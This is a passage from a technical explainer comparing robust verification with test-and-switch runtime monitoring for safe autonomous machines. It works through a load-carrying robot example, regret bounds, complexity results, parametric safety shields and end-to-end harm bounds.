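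The theorem measures harm by the posterior rather than by real-world outcomes, and it does not establish whether the data are good enough for the posterior to recognise the hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, presents the predictor as a guardrail for the most advanced AI systems. It also says the argument does not cover honest one-off mistakes, deliberate misuse, or larger systems built on the predictor. The 2024 bounds account for uncertainty about the world but assume a correct posterior, so a complete argument would need both the theorem and the bounds.

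### Why the class must contain the truth

Both harm bounds require the true theory to have a prior weight above zero. A theory with no prior weight gets no posterior weight, however well it fits the data. If the true theory is missing from the list, the posterior may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Bengio and colleagues show that the posterior here swings forever between the two theories, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each.

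The posterior can also settle on a theory that is too optimistic. Suppose the robot's grip slips with probability 0.08 right after a slip and less often otherwise, averaging 10 slips per 1,000 steps. The robot would then drop the load in nearly 6% of runs. Of the three theories on the engineers' list, the dry one fits this grip best, so the posterior would settle on it, and under that theory the probability of harm is 0.001.

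A longer list of hypotheses helps, but it can't solve the problem in general. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, argue that an exact description of the physical world would take far more computing power than any agent in it has. The problem is harder when the environment contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe two players, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may not belong to the class. If one player uses such a strategy, the other faces an opponent that its hypotheses don't include.

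### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, weakens the requirement by allowing incomplete hypotheses. A hypothesis assigns each action a credal set instead of a single probability distribution. At each step, the outcome may follow any distribution in the set for the chosen action, and which one it follows may depend on everything that has happened so far. A hypothesis is true if the actual distribution is always in the set, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

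Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but the robot can describe the people around it only by a set of possible behaviours, which may also change in response to the robot. For the carrying robot, a partial hypothesis might be that the grip slips with probability at most 0.012 after a clean step and at most 0.1 after a slip. This hypothesis is true of the grip that slips with probability 0.08 after a slip, but none of the three complete theories is. Under the partial hypothesis, the worst-case probability of harm is about 0.11 per run, so the robot should use the fallback.

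Infra-Bayesian learning adds a level to the credal sets discussed earlier. In robust verification, more data shrinks a single set of complete models. An infra-Bayesian learner uses data to find out which partial hypotheses are true, but it isn't expected to learn how the environment behaves within the set each hypothesis allows.

The guarantees concern regret. For each hypothesis, every action has a worst-case average reward, and the hypothesis's value V is the highest of these. After T rounds, the regret is

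R = T × V − (the average total reward the learner earns).

Suppose each run is one round, a normal run earns 1, a slow run earns a third, and harm costs 50. If the slip probability never exceeds 0.02, the chance of harm on a normal run is at most 0.008, so normal carrying earns at least 1 − 50 × 0.008 = 0.6 per run on average, and V is 0.6. If this hypothesis is in the class and true, a learner whose regret grows more slowly than T will eventually average at least about 0.6 per run, even if the slip probability keeps changing within that limit.

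Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced this setting for bandits and proved regret bounds for some classes of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to tasks with many steps. For tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm's regret over T episodes grows no faster than H√(S³AT), apart from constants and logarithms. For the carrying robot, with four states, two modes and 1,000 steps, the bound would guarantee an average shortfall below 1% of the maximum reward only after more than a million runs. The learner may do much better than that, but the bound alone does not justify deploying a machine. Their algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems.

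Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with an efficient algorithm. In it, actions and outcomes are points in balls, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The algorithm's regret grows roughly as √T, which is close to the best possible. Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the natural shape for the probabilities of several distinct events.

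A regret bound limits the total loss, not the probability of harm in any one run, so it is not a safety guarantee. Kosoy and Pathak's learner is also deliberately optimistic. It starts with a small set of outcomes that it treats as possible and enlarges the set when its observations fall outside it, whereas robust verification starts with a wide set and shrinks it. An optimistic learner would try normal carrying to find out whether it is dangerous.

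### What test-and-switch needs from a list of alternatives

Test-and-switch can control false alarms without a list of alternative models, because its bets only have to be fair under the nominal model. Failing to consider the true model therefore can't raise the false-alarm rate, though it can invalidate a Bayesian harm bound.

A guarantee of detecting a wrong model does depend on alternatives, because the test is only guaranteed to make money against environments that its bets were designed to detect. The bet for the clustered grip is based on a 0.3 probability of a slip after a slip, but it also makes money if the real probability is 0.15. It loses money in the long run if the real probability is below about 0.09, so it will probably miss the grip with a probability of 0.08, which drops the load in nearly 6% of runs.

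The engineers could add a bet designed for a probability of 0.1, which makes money against that grip. But the grip slips only about ten times per 1,000 steps, so the test can rarely place this bet. With a third of the money on it and an alpha of 0.05, the alarm would take more than 4,000 steps to go off, or over four full runs.

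## How much useful work each design gives up

Under robust verification, the carrying robot works slowly until the data have ruled out every dangerous slip rate. Under test-and-switch, it carries normally from the first step but loses work later because of unnecessary alarms and limits on what the main policy may do.

### Waiting for data

Suppose the robot arrives at a site with no log, the real slip rate is p = 0.01, and the engineers accept a coverage error of delta = 0.001. With the Poisson limit, they need about 1,500 logged steps, containing the expected 15 slips, before the limit falls below 0.0217 and the verifier permits normal carrying. The robot works at a third of its normal rate while collecting those steps, so it gives up 1,000 steps' worth of work, the output of one full run.

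A 1,500-step log passes only if it contains 15 slips or fewer, which happens a little more than half the time. A nine-in-ten chance of passing requires about 2,400 steps.

| Real slip probability p | Harm per run under normal carrying | Logged steps needed at delta = 0.05 | Logged steps needed at delta = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 220 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 500 | 1,500 |
| 0.015 | 0.003 | 1,400 | 4,500 |
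| 0.02 | 0.008 | 20,000 | 70,000 |

Making delta 50 times smaller makes the log roughly three times longer. Raising the real rate from 0.01 to 0.02 makes the log at least 40 times longer, because the engineers have to distinguish 0.02 from 0.0217. A very small delta is therefore rarely the main reason for a slow start. At p = 0.02 the robot meets its requirement, but it would have to work slowly for about 70 runs to prove it.

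### Caution that more data cannot remove

Some caution comes from simplifying the model, and a longer log doesn't reduce it. Suppose engineers merge "one slip" and "two slips in a row" into a single state, "some slips". From that state the next slip may or may not drop the load, so the verifier has to assume that it does, and two slips in a row count as harm. At p = 0.01 the worst-case probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.094, even if the engineers know p exactly. Normal carrying would pass only if p were below about 0.003. Dividing a drone's positions into regions that are too large has the same effect, and using smaller regions fixes it.

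Rectangularity has a similar effect. Suppose a cart takes a load up one ramp and down another. Let t measure how far back the load sits, from 0 at the front to 1 at the back. A load near the back can tip the cart on the way up, and a load near the front can tip it on the way down. The probability of harm is 0.1t on the first ramp and 0.1(1 − t) on the second, and the engineers know only that t lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of harm on the whole journey is

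1 − (1 − 0.1t)(1 − 0.1(1 − t)) = 0.1 − 0.01t(1 − t),

which is at most about 0.098. In a rectangular analysis, however, nature may choose t separately for each ramp. It picks 0.8 for the way up and 0.2 for the way down, so each ramp has a harm probability of 0.08 and the journey has one of 1 − 0.92², or about 0.154. No real load can sit at both ends of the cart.

If the requirement is a harm probability of at most 0.1, the cart meets it for every possible t, and the engineers need no data. Under the rectangular analysis, the cart passes only if they can show that t is within about 0.013 of the middle. If it doesn't pass, they might easily mistake the problem for a lack of data and spend months measuring loads.

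The carrying robot doesn't have this problem. A rectangular analysis lets p differ between "zero slips" and "one slip", but the highest p is the worst choice in every state, so the extra freedom doesn't make the worst case any worse. Rectangularity reduces useful work when the same unknown quantity makes one part of the task more dangerous and another part safer.

Shared unknowns of this kind are common. Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, give the example of a patient's genetic background, which affects many of the changes in health that a medical model describes. They also point out that estimating all the probabilities jointly links them, because a joint confidence region allows a large error in one only if the errors in the others are small.

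*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that fully independent choices by nature can make policies overly conservative, and lists weaker forms of rectangularity that remain efficient to compute. In the best known of these, nature chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. That wouldn't help the cart, because its ramps are different states. Engineers can use the definition from Suilen and colleagues to check for this problem by looking for an unknown that appears in the transition probabilities of more than one state.

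In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) recover much of the lost work while keeping rectangular sets. In their example, a Mars rover communicates through two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the chance of a successful message is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where the engineers know the weights v₁ and v₂ but not the channels' reliabilities θ₁ and θ₂. The method first computes an ordinary confidence interval for each transition. It then keeps only the pairs of reliabilities that fit every interval, and recomputes each interval from those pairs. Evidence from one position therefore narrows the intervals at all the others. If no pair fits, the formula is probably wrong.

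Schnitzer and colleagues gave both methods the same 100,000 simulated runs and required 99.9% confidence. The table shows the range of values each method could establish for the policy that is best in the true model.

| Benchmark | Separate intervals | Intervals narrowed through shared unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover, smallest version (probability of success) | 0 to 0.797 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
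| Aircraft, largest version (probability of success) | 0.628 to 0.92 | 0.754 to 0.85 |
| Betting game, largest version (expected reward) | 17.5 to 263 | 56.5 to 65.5 |

With separate intervals, the verifier couldn't guarantee the rover any chance of success. The comparison is fair to the older method, because that method already pooled data from transitions with identical formulas. However, the gain depends on knowing the right formulas. An engineer who wrongly assumed that two channels were the same would get intervals that were narrow and wrong.

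### False alarms and a fallback without an end

If test-and-switch has the right nominal model, an alarm level of 0.05 means the robot loses work in at most 5% of runs. Even if every false alarm came at the first step, the robot would lose 667 steps' worth of work in one run out of 20, or about 33 per run on average. It would take at least 30 runs for these losses to add up to robust verification's initial loss of 1,000. For a short job, test-and-switch clearly gives up less work, as long as the model is right.

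Over a long deployment, the amount of useful work lost depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose the engineers restart the test for every run but never let the robot leave the fallback. If the chance of a false alarm is at its 5% limit in each run, there is a 99% chance of at least one within 100 runs, and the robot spends about 80 of those runs in the fallback on average. It therefore ends up slower than under robust verification.

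A single test for the whole deployment limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%, but a robot that has a false alarm loses two thirds of its output for good. The engineers therefore need a rule for leaving the fallback. In the Simplex architecture, the decision module returns control to the faster controller when the system is safe and stable again (*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, 2025). A model test can't use that rule, because carrying a load steadily close to the floor doesn't show that the rejected model was right. The test needs new evidence about p, which takes many hundreds of steps to collect in the slow mode.

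Wang and Si describe a schedule that keeps the total loss bounded. Their policy works in increasingly long stages. In each stage, it follows the best policy for one candidate model and runs an anytime-valid test of that model. If the test rejects the model, a learning algorithm takes over until the stage ends. The false-alarm probability shrinks from stage to stage. They prove that, however long the policy runs, its expected total reward falls at most a constant amount behind what the best robust policy's guaranteed long-run average would yield over the same time.

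Their learning algorithm explores, which is too risky for a dangerous machine, but the schedule also works with a verified fallback. Suppose the carrying robot's first stage lasts one run and each later stage is twice as long, while the alarm level starts at 0.05 and falls to a quarter of its value at each stage. The expected loss from false alarms is then at most 67 steps' worth of work over the robot's whole life. However, detection becomes slower. By the tenth stage, which lasts 512 runs, the alarm level is about 0.0000002, and a grip that is wet from the start of the stage sets off the alarm after roughly 1,170 steps instead of 228.

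### Alarms about harmless errors

A correct alarm can also waste work. The robot's test accumulates evidence against the nominal model on average whenever p is above about 0.018, while normal carrying meets the requirement up to 0.0217. Between those values, the nominal model is wrong but the robot is safe, and the test will almost certainly switch it to the fallback if it runs long enough. At p = 0.02, the switch takes about 1,500 steps.

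Robust verification does badly at the same site, where it needs 70,000 steps to approve normal carrying. Both designs work poorly for machines close to their safety limits. Testing an interval instead of the exact nominal model avoids some false alarms but delays alarms for unsafe robots, so engineers must choose between stopping some safe robots and letting some unsafe ones run longer.

### Keeping the fallback within reach

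Test-and-switch gives up some useful work even if no alarm ever sounds, because the main policy must avoid states from which the fallback can't recover. If the car described earlier must also be able to stop within its 40 metres on ice, it has to stay below about 12.6 metres per second instead of 20, which makes it 37% slower even on dry days.

The size of this loss depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the machine can recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes three approaches. Engineers can derive simple switching conditions in advance, which are quick to check but conservative when the certificate behind them is restrictive. They can compute proofs while the machine runs. Or they can approximate the recoverable states with a fixed ellipsoid, which is also quick to check but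 conservative if the machine's motion is nonlinear.

The loss from a fixed ellipsoid can be large. Suppose a drone could recover from any combination of three position and three speed values within certain limits, so that the recoverable states formed a six-dimensional box. The largest ellipsoid inside that box contains about 8% of its volume, so the switch would treat the other 92% of the safe states as unsafe. However, a real recoverable region is unlikely to be a box, and the drone may seldom visit the corners.

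Newer versions of Simplex let the two controllers cooperate to avoid unnecessary switches. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions an earlier design in which the safe controller passes limited information to the complex one, and extends this cooperation from control to perception. This may reduce the useful work lost, but it also links two components whose independence was part of the safety argument.

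### Measured losses

Most published comparisons use small simulations. The most direct one is *Bayesian Ambiguity Contraction-based Adaptive Robust Markov Decision Processes for Adversarial Surveillance Missions* (2025), which ran three planners on the same missions. A nominal planner relied on a single model, a static robust planner kept its credal set fixed, and an adaptive robust planner shrank its set as data arrived. The static planner earned the least reward. The adaptive planner also started low, but its reward from observations rose towards the nominal planner's. The nominal planner was exposed to the adversary notably more often than the other two. The two robust planners had similar exposure rates until around step 500, after which the adaptive planner's rate was lower.

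The adaptive planner is the closest of these to robust verification as described here, since it keeps updating its credal set. Its results suggest that much of the loss of useful work is temporary if the environment stays the same. The static planner shows how much useful work is lost to caution if engineers build the set once and never update it.

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) found a similar trade-off. It varied the uncertainty budget, which sets how far the environment may depart from the planning model, from 0.1 to 0.9, and a probability in the real environment from 0.2 to 0.8. Planners with small budgets did better when the real probability matched or exceeded the one used for planning, but their success rate dropped significantly when it was lower. Large budgets helped when the real probability was at most 0.6 and could reduce performance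 above that. So a builder who expects the environment to be at least as favourable as the model may give up performance for little benefit by planning robustly.

*Optimality of Linear Policies in Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) offers a good way to measure this loss. It studies a standard control problem with linear dynamics and a cost that grows with the square of the error. For each size of credal set, it computes how much more the robust policy costs than the nominal policy if the nominal model is right, and how much more the nominal policy costs in the worst case. Across ten random problems, the robust policy's worst-case costs were much lower, especially for large sets. These problems had only two dimensions and two time steps, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about a real machine, but any builder can calculate the same two numbers for their own machine.

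A nominal policy can perform much worse than a robust one in the worst case. In *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the robust controllers earned worst-case averages of 0, −0.075 and 0.4 per step in three small models, while the nominal controllers earned −2, −1 and 0.1. The nominal controllers had chosen risky actions whose good outcomes depended on the reference model. However, they ran without a monitor, and test-and-switch would replace such a controller after an alarm. The nominal figures therefore overstate the losses under test-and-switch, except during the detection delay.

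Figures for how much useful work false alarms waste are harder to find in this literature. In the taxiing experiment by Sinha and colleagues, fewer than one stop in five was unnecessary at a 10% tolerance, but that alarm was set using recorded failures, which a test of a nominal model doesn't have.

### When the verifier forbids everything

Robust verification rejects every action if the plausible models can't tell dangerous actions from safe ones. Suppose an AI system writes code for a server, and some harmless-looking programs would open a security hole. If the models don't identify which programs those are, every program is dangerous under at least one model. A model that could identify them might need to be nearly as good at reading code as the AI system itself. In that case, most of the work is building a model that predicts well, and caution about its errors doesn't replace that work.

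Collecting more data can help. On the frozen lake, the shielded policies that Galesloot and colleagues trained on short logs were too cautious to reach the goal, but those trained on long enough logs did as well as the unshielded policies. However, more data helps only if the models make different predictions about something the log records. If two models of a program differ only in what happens when an attacker sends one particular input, no amount of ordinary traffic will distinguish them.

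A finer model can recover useful work when more data can't. Suppose the carrying robot works at a site where half the runs have dry loads, with p = 0.01, and half have wet ones, with p = 0.03. A verifier that can't tell them apart must assume 0.03, so the robot always works slowly and does a third of its normal work. If the model includes a moisture sensor, the robot can carry dry loads at normal speed and do two thirds of its normal work. But the engineers then need a log of about 1,500 steps for dry loads alone, and evidence that the sensor is reliable.

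The model needs finer detail only to predict the quantities in the safety specification for the actions that the system can take. For example, engineers can prove that a program stops within a fixed time without modelling the people who use it. This argument is strong for narrow requirements but much weaker for one such as "harm nobody", where almost anything in the environment may matter.

Another reply is to judge policies by their worst-case regret instead of their worst-case reward. A policy's regret under a plausible model is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for that model. A policy with small worst-case regret does nearly as well as possible under every plausible model, and a model under which every policy does badly no longer determines which policy is chosen.

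Engelen, Junges and colleagues reduce regret further by preparing several policies in advance and choosing among them during operation (*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026). In their introductory example, an actuator has an unknown slip level between 0 and 1, and its chance of success falls with the square of the distance between that level and the level it is calibrated for. A single calibration at 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4. Choosing among calibrations at 0, 1/2 and 1 reduces the worst-case regret to 1/16.

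They also tested the method on a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling and air pressure, where the highest possible value was 2,080. The estimated worst-case regret was 14.28 with one policy, 3.86 with two and 0.80 with ten. These estimates come from 1,000 sampled environments, so the true worst case may be higher. They also apply only if the system already knows which policy is best. When a selection algorithm had to find the best of the ten by trying them, only about half of its runs had succeeded after 10,000 trials, although the policy it recommended by then was nearly as good as the best one.

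Regret doesn't answer the objection where safety is at stake, because it changes the standard an action must meet. Suppose the carrying robot's p is either 0.01 or 0.03, a normal run scores 1, a slow run scores a third, and harm subtracts 40. Normal carrying then averages 0.96 if p is 0.01 and −0.04 if p is 0.03, while slow carrying averages about 0.33 in both cases. The worst-case rule chooses slow carrying. The largest regret is 0.63 for slow carrying, when p is 0.01, and 0.37 for normal carrying, when p is 0.03. The regret rule therefore chooses normal carrying, which causes harm in 2.6% of runs if p is 0.03. Trying out policies to find the best one also means running some that are unsafe. Engineers can use regret to choose among policies that already meet the safety requirement under every plausible model, but it doesn't increase the number of policies that do.

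## What each design costs to compute

For the carrying robot, verifying normal carrying takes 1,000 rounds over four states, and the betting test multiplies one number by 3 or 0.98 at each step. Both designs need more computation for a machine with millions of states. Test-and-switch requires a small calculation at every step, while robust verification does nearly all its computation before deployment but may have to repeat it as data arrive.

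### Two proofs and a test

Test-and-switch requires verifying the main policy once, under the nominal model, and robustly verifying the simpler fallback and the route to it.

After that, the machine only runs the test. Kurečka and colleagues timed their tests on a single processor core. In the slowest environment, a step took between 0.02 milliseconds for the transition-wise bets and 6.5 milliseconds for the mixture of 300 betting strategies. That environment has only 273 states, but some of them have up to 125 possible next states. The largest benchmark has 18 million states and was faster per step. The time for one step of the mixture is proportional to

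K × n × (d + log n),

where K is the number of strategies, n the number of possible next states and d the number of features. The size of the whole model doesn't appear, because the test uses only the model's predictions for the current state.

At 6.5 milliseconds per step, the test can process about 150 steps per second, which is enough for a warehouse robot but too slow for a drone whose controller acts 500 times per second. Several cores can share the work because the 300 strategies don't depend on each other. For the drone, the test could also bet on only every fourth step. The alarm level would still hold, but the alarm would take about four times as long to go off.

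### Why intervals are cheap

An ordinary verifier updates a state by averaging the next states' probabilities of harm. With intervals, the verifier must first find the worst allowed transition probabilities. The only work that the method from the ramp example adds is ranking the next states by probability of harm, which takes fewer than 1,000 comparisons for 125 next states. The model also needs about twice the memory, because each transition has a lower and an upper limit.

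A naive algorithm would try every extreme distribution. Suppose an action has 21 possible outcomes, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42. In an extreme distribution, ten outcomes are at the lower limit, ten are at the upper limit and one is in between, so this single action has nearly 3.9 million extreme distributions. Bahmani and colleagues use intervals like these to show that translating the model into an explicit game against nature can make it exponentially larger. Their method solves small linear programs instead.

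Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) prove in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the update also stays fast for many other rectangular sets, including all those defined by linear inequalities.

### What linked probabilities cost

Most of the exact results concern a slightly different task from the carrying robot's. The system collects rewards forever, discounted by a fixed factor at each step, and engineers check whether the worst-case total reaches a given threshold. The table covers convex sets.

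| What nature may choose | Checking one given policy | Deciding whether any policy is good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for each state and action separately | Polynomial time | In NP, and at least as hard as parity games |
| Probabilities for each state separately, linked across its actions | Polynomial time | In PSPACE |
| Probabilities linked across states | NP-hard | NP-hard |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For a problem in NP, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, though the computation may take exponentially long. A parity game is a two-player game on a graph, and whether such games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question.

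According to the survey by Suilen and colleagues, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved the results for checking a policy in 2013, assuming that nature picks the probabilities once and then keeps them. If the set is not convex, even checking a policy is NP-hard in general, with or without rectangularity. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proves the first two results for finding a policy, for sets defined by linear inequalities. The last entry follows from the one beside it because the two tasks are the same when each state has only one action.

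Suilen and Pérez also prove that policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and improves it, takes polynomial time on fully rectangular sets if the discount factor is fixed. Their bound is loose, allowing almost two billion rounds for 1,000 states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.99. In *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets*, Asadi (2026) shows that the difficulty also depends on how the distance between distributions is measured. He proves efficient bounds for evaluating a policy when the set limits either the sum of all the errors in a distribution or the largest single error, and hardness results for some measures in between.

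A builder who already has a policy and a rectangular set therefore has one of the easy cases in the table. The computation gets harder when one unknown affects several states, as the load's position does for the cart with two ramps.

When there are only one or two shared unknowns, engineers can split the range of each into small pieces and run the fast rectangular analysis on every piece. The cart's load position t lies between 0.2 and 0.8. With that range split into 35 equal pieces, the worst case in every piece is below 0.1, so the cart meets its requirement. The undivided analysis gave a worst case of 0.154. The number of analyses grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Six shared unknowns with 35 pieces each need about 1.8 billion analyses, which would take 58 years at one per second.

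*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes a programming language in which checking only the two ends of each unknown probability's range gives the exact answer, because no run uses the same unknown twice. In the paper's simplest example, a robot makes two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Checking the four combinations of end values shows that the robot reaches its goal with a probability between 0.36 and 0.81. But k unknowns have 2ᵏ combinations, which is about a million for 20 unknowns and a trillion for 40.

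The language also has two ways to avoid the enumeration. One carries lower and upper limits through the calculation in a single pass, which gives a safe bound that may be too pessimistic. The other searches for the worst case by following the slope of the result, but it can stop at a combination that is only locally the worst, so a safety proof can't rely on it. When a run uses an unknown more than once, even checking all the ends of the ranges can miss the worst case. Suppose a door sticks with probability q at each attempt, and harm occurs if it sticks on the first attempt and flies open on the second. The probability of harm is q(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.5, in the middle of the range.

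### Sizes and times

Meggendorfer and colleagues report that their prototype solves rectangular models with a million states in under a minute on an ordinary computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, and is several orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools. Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024), in *IntervalMDP.jl*, compared tools for interval models on 35 benchmarks, computing worst cases over 200 steps. These are the times for the largest model.

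| Tool | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| bmdp-tool | 6,865 |
| PRISM | 1,235 |
| IntervalMDP.jl on the main processor | 372 |
| IntervalMDP.jl on a graphics card | 30 |

The graphics card was inexpensive and had 6 gigabytes of memory. It helped only for models with more than about 25,000 transitions, since the overhead outweighs the gain for smaller ones. Mathiesen and colleagues say memory is a common bottleneck, especially on graphics cards, which usually have less of it.

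Memory quickly becomes the limit when engineers divide continuous motion into discrete states. A drone described by three position values and three speed values has a million states if each value's range is split into ten intervals, and 64 million if it is split into 20. With 64 million states, ten actions per state, and 100 possible next states per action, the bounds on the transition probabilities alone would take up about a terabyte.

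Value iteration can also give a wrong answer if it stops too early. It starts from a harm probability of zero and works upwards, so an unfinished calculation understates the danger. Many tools stop when no value changes by more than a small amount, such as 0.00001. Suppose the carrying robot had no time limit. At p = 0.01, that rule would stop after three rounds and report a harm probability of 0.000001, although a robot that carries forever is certain to drop its load. Meggendorfer and colleagues compute a second sequence that starts too high and works downwards, and stop only when the two are close. After three rounds, they would know only that the robot's probability of harm lies between 0.000001 and 1. The problem doesn't arise for the robot's actual requirement, which covers 1,000 steps and so needs exactly 1,000 rounds.

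### Verifying again as the data accumulate

When an observation shrinks the credal set, the old safety proof still holds, because a policy that is safe under every model in a set is also safe under every model in any subset of it. Engineers therefore need a new verification only when they want to permit a less cautious policy, rather than after every observation.

They can therefore verify each time the log doubles in length, which makes ten verifications between 1,000 and a million logged steps. If they use confidence sequences, they don't have to fix these moments in advance. The computer can also start from the previous worst-case values instead of from zero. Those values are never too low for the smaller set, so updating them always gives valid upper bounds on harm, even if the computer stops early.

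Rejected models must be able to return to the set, however, if the system is to notice a change in the environment. When one returns, the old proof doesn't cover the larger set, so the robot has to use its slower fallback until a new verification finishes. If verification takes an hour, a robot that responds to a wet grip this way works slowly for that hour.

Engineers could avoid this delay by preparing a table of safe actions for each possible model. With five unknowns and ten values for each, they would need 100,000 tables.

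### One proof with symbols for the unknowns

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) remove the repeated verification in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. Engineers prove safety once, with symbols in place of the unknown quantities, and the machine fills in the numbers while it runs.

In their main example, a train must stop before a certain point on the track. Its controller commands an acceleration u, but the train really accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. θ describes how strongly the train responds, and φ is a constant push, which could come from a slope. The controller knows a lower limit θ₁ and an upper limit θ₂ on θ, and an upper limit φ₁ on φ. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is sure to brake at θ₁B − φ₁ or more, so from speed v it needs at most

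v² / (2(θ₁B − φ₁))

metres to stop. The shield allows the controller's command only if the train could still stop in time after following it until the next decision. Otherwise the shield brakes.

Suppose the train travels at 20 metres per second and B is 1. With θ₁ = 0.7 and φ₁ = 0.2, the shield must reserve 400 metres. If measurements later raise θ₁ to 0.9 and lower φ₁ to 0.1, 250 metres are enough. The proof covers both cases because it holds for any limits that are correct and leave some braking power. It robustly verifies every credal set the run might produce, and the train only has to evaluate one formula at each decision.

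The engineers must prove several things about such a shield:

- if the train is in a state that the shield counts as safe, it is still in one after the next decision and the motion that follows;
- every state that the shield counts as safe meets the safety requirement;
- in every such state, the shield allows at least one action;
- tighter limits never turn a safe state into an unsafe one;
- each rule for calculating new limits from measurements is correct.

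A computer can always settle these questions if the unknowns are plain numbers and the equations of motion have polynomial solutions. Otherwise, a person may have to help with the proof.

The limits come from noisy measurements, so each new limit may be wrong. The engineers set a safety budget, such as a total error probability of one in a million, and each calculation uses part of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and a calculation uses a tenth of the budget, a limit based on one measurement needs a margin of 0.52. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the margin to 0.052. When too little of the budget is left, the train keeps its old limits.

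A learning algorithm may choose when to spend the budget and how to weight the measurements, but it must not see the measured values when it chooses, because it might keep only the most favourable ones. For the same reason, the train can't reuse a measurement in a later calculation.

Unknowns may also vary along the way, as in another example where the track has an unknown slope that changes gradually. A measurement then becomes less informative as the train moves away from where it was taken. If the effect of the slope changes by at most 0.001 per metre, a measurement from 100 metres back needs an extra margin of 0.1. The learning algorithm has to balance this extra margin against the benefit of averaging many measurements.

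Feng and colleagues apply the method to four case studies, which include kinds of uncertainty that they say earlier methods can't handle. They also show that an agent can learn how to use its safety budget, which they believe nobody had done before.

The carrying robot allows an even simpler version. A run contains 998 groups of three consecutive steps, and each group consists entirely of slips with probability p³, so the probability of harm is below 1,000p³ for any p. Reverifying then means checking whether the current upper limit on p is at most 0.0215. The exact threshold is 0.0217, so this check is only slightly stricter than necessary.

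### Learned world models

None of these methods comes close to verifying a policy against a large learned model, such as a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show. Such a network might describe each moment with 32 variables that can each take 32 values, which gives about 10⁴⁸ possible states, while the solvers above handle millions. This is an obstacle for both designs, because test-and-switch also needs a proof, although under only one model.

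A credal set makes the problem harder. The natural set would contain every network that fits the data well, but changing one weight in a network can change its predictions in every state. The probabilities are therefore linked across states, which puts the problem in the NP-hard row of the table. Engineers could make the set rectangular by giving each prediction its own interval, but the set would then include combinations of errors that no single network would make.

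Parametric proofs don't require listing states, but someone has to write equations for the motion and find a condition that stays true from one decision to the next. That is possible for a train, but nobody knows how to write such equations for how camera images of a crowded street change.

The test is the part most likely to scale. If the network predicts its 32 variables separately, a test has to process 1,024 probabilities per step, about eight times as many as in the slowest environment that Kurečka and colleagues timed. They suggest applying their tests to learned models with discrete variables, but they haven't tried it. Such a test could use only the information that the network keeps when it translates each camera image into the 32 variables. If the network discards the signs that a load is wet, the test can't use them as evidence.

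## Deriving a bound that holds in the real environment

To bound how often the carrying robot drops its load on someone at a real site, the engineers need an end-to-end bound, which is an upper bound on the probability of harm in the real environment with all its assumptions stated. The verifier's result and the test's alarm level don't provide this, because the verifier computes the probability of harm under a model, and the alarm level limits how often the test rejects a correct model.

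### Adding the coverage error to the worst case

For robust verification, the derivation takes one step. Suppose the engineers collect a log, build a credal set from it with coverage error delta, and verify that the probability of harm is at most h under every model in the set. If the set contains the true model, the real probability of harm is at most h. If the set leaves it out, the proof gives no protection, and the engineers have to assume that harm is certain. That case has probability at most delta, so

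P(harm in a run) ≤ delta + h.

With the earlier log of 5,000 steps and 50 slips, delta = 0.001 gives an upper limit on p of 0.0152 and a worst-case harm of 0.0034. Adding delta gives a bound of 0.0044, which meets the 1% requirement. At delta = 0.01, the worst-case harm falls to 0.0026 but the bound rises to 0.0126, so normal carrying fails the requirement.

With a short log, the total may exceed the limit at every delta. If the log has 10 slips in 1,000 steps, delta = 0.01 gives a worst case of 0.008, and adding delta makes the total 0.018. Reducing delta to 0.001 raises the worst case to nearly 0.014, for a total of 0.015. No delta brings the total below about 0.014, so the engineers need more data.

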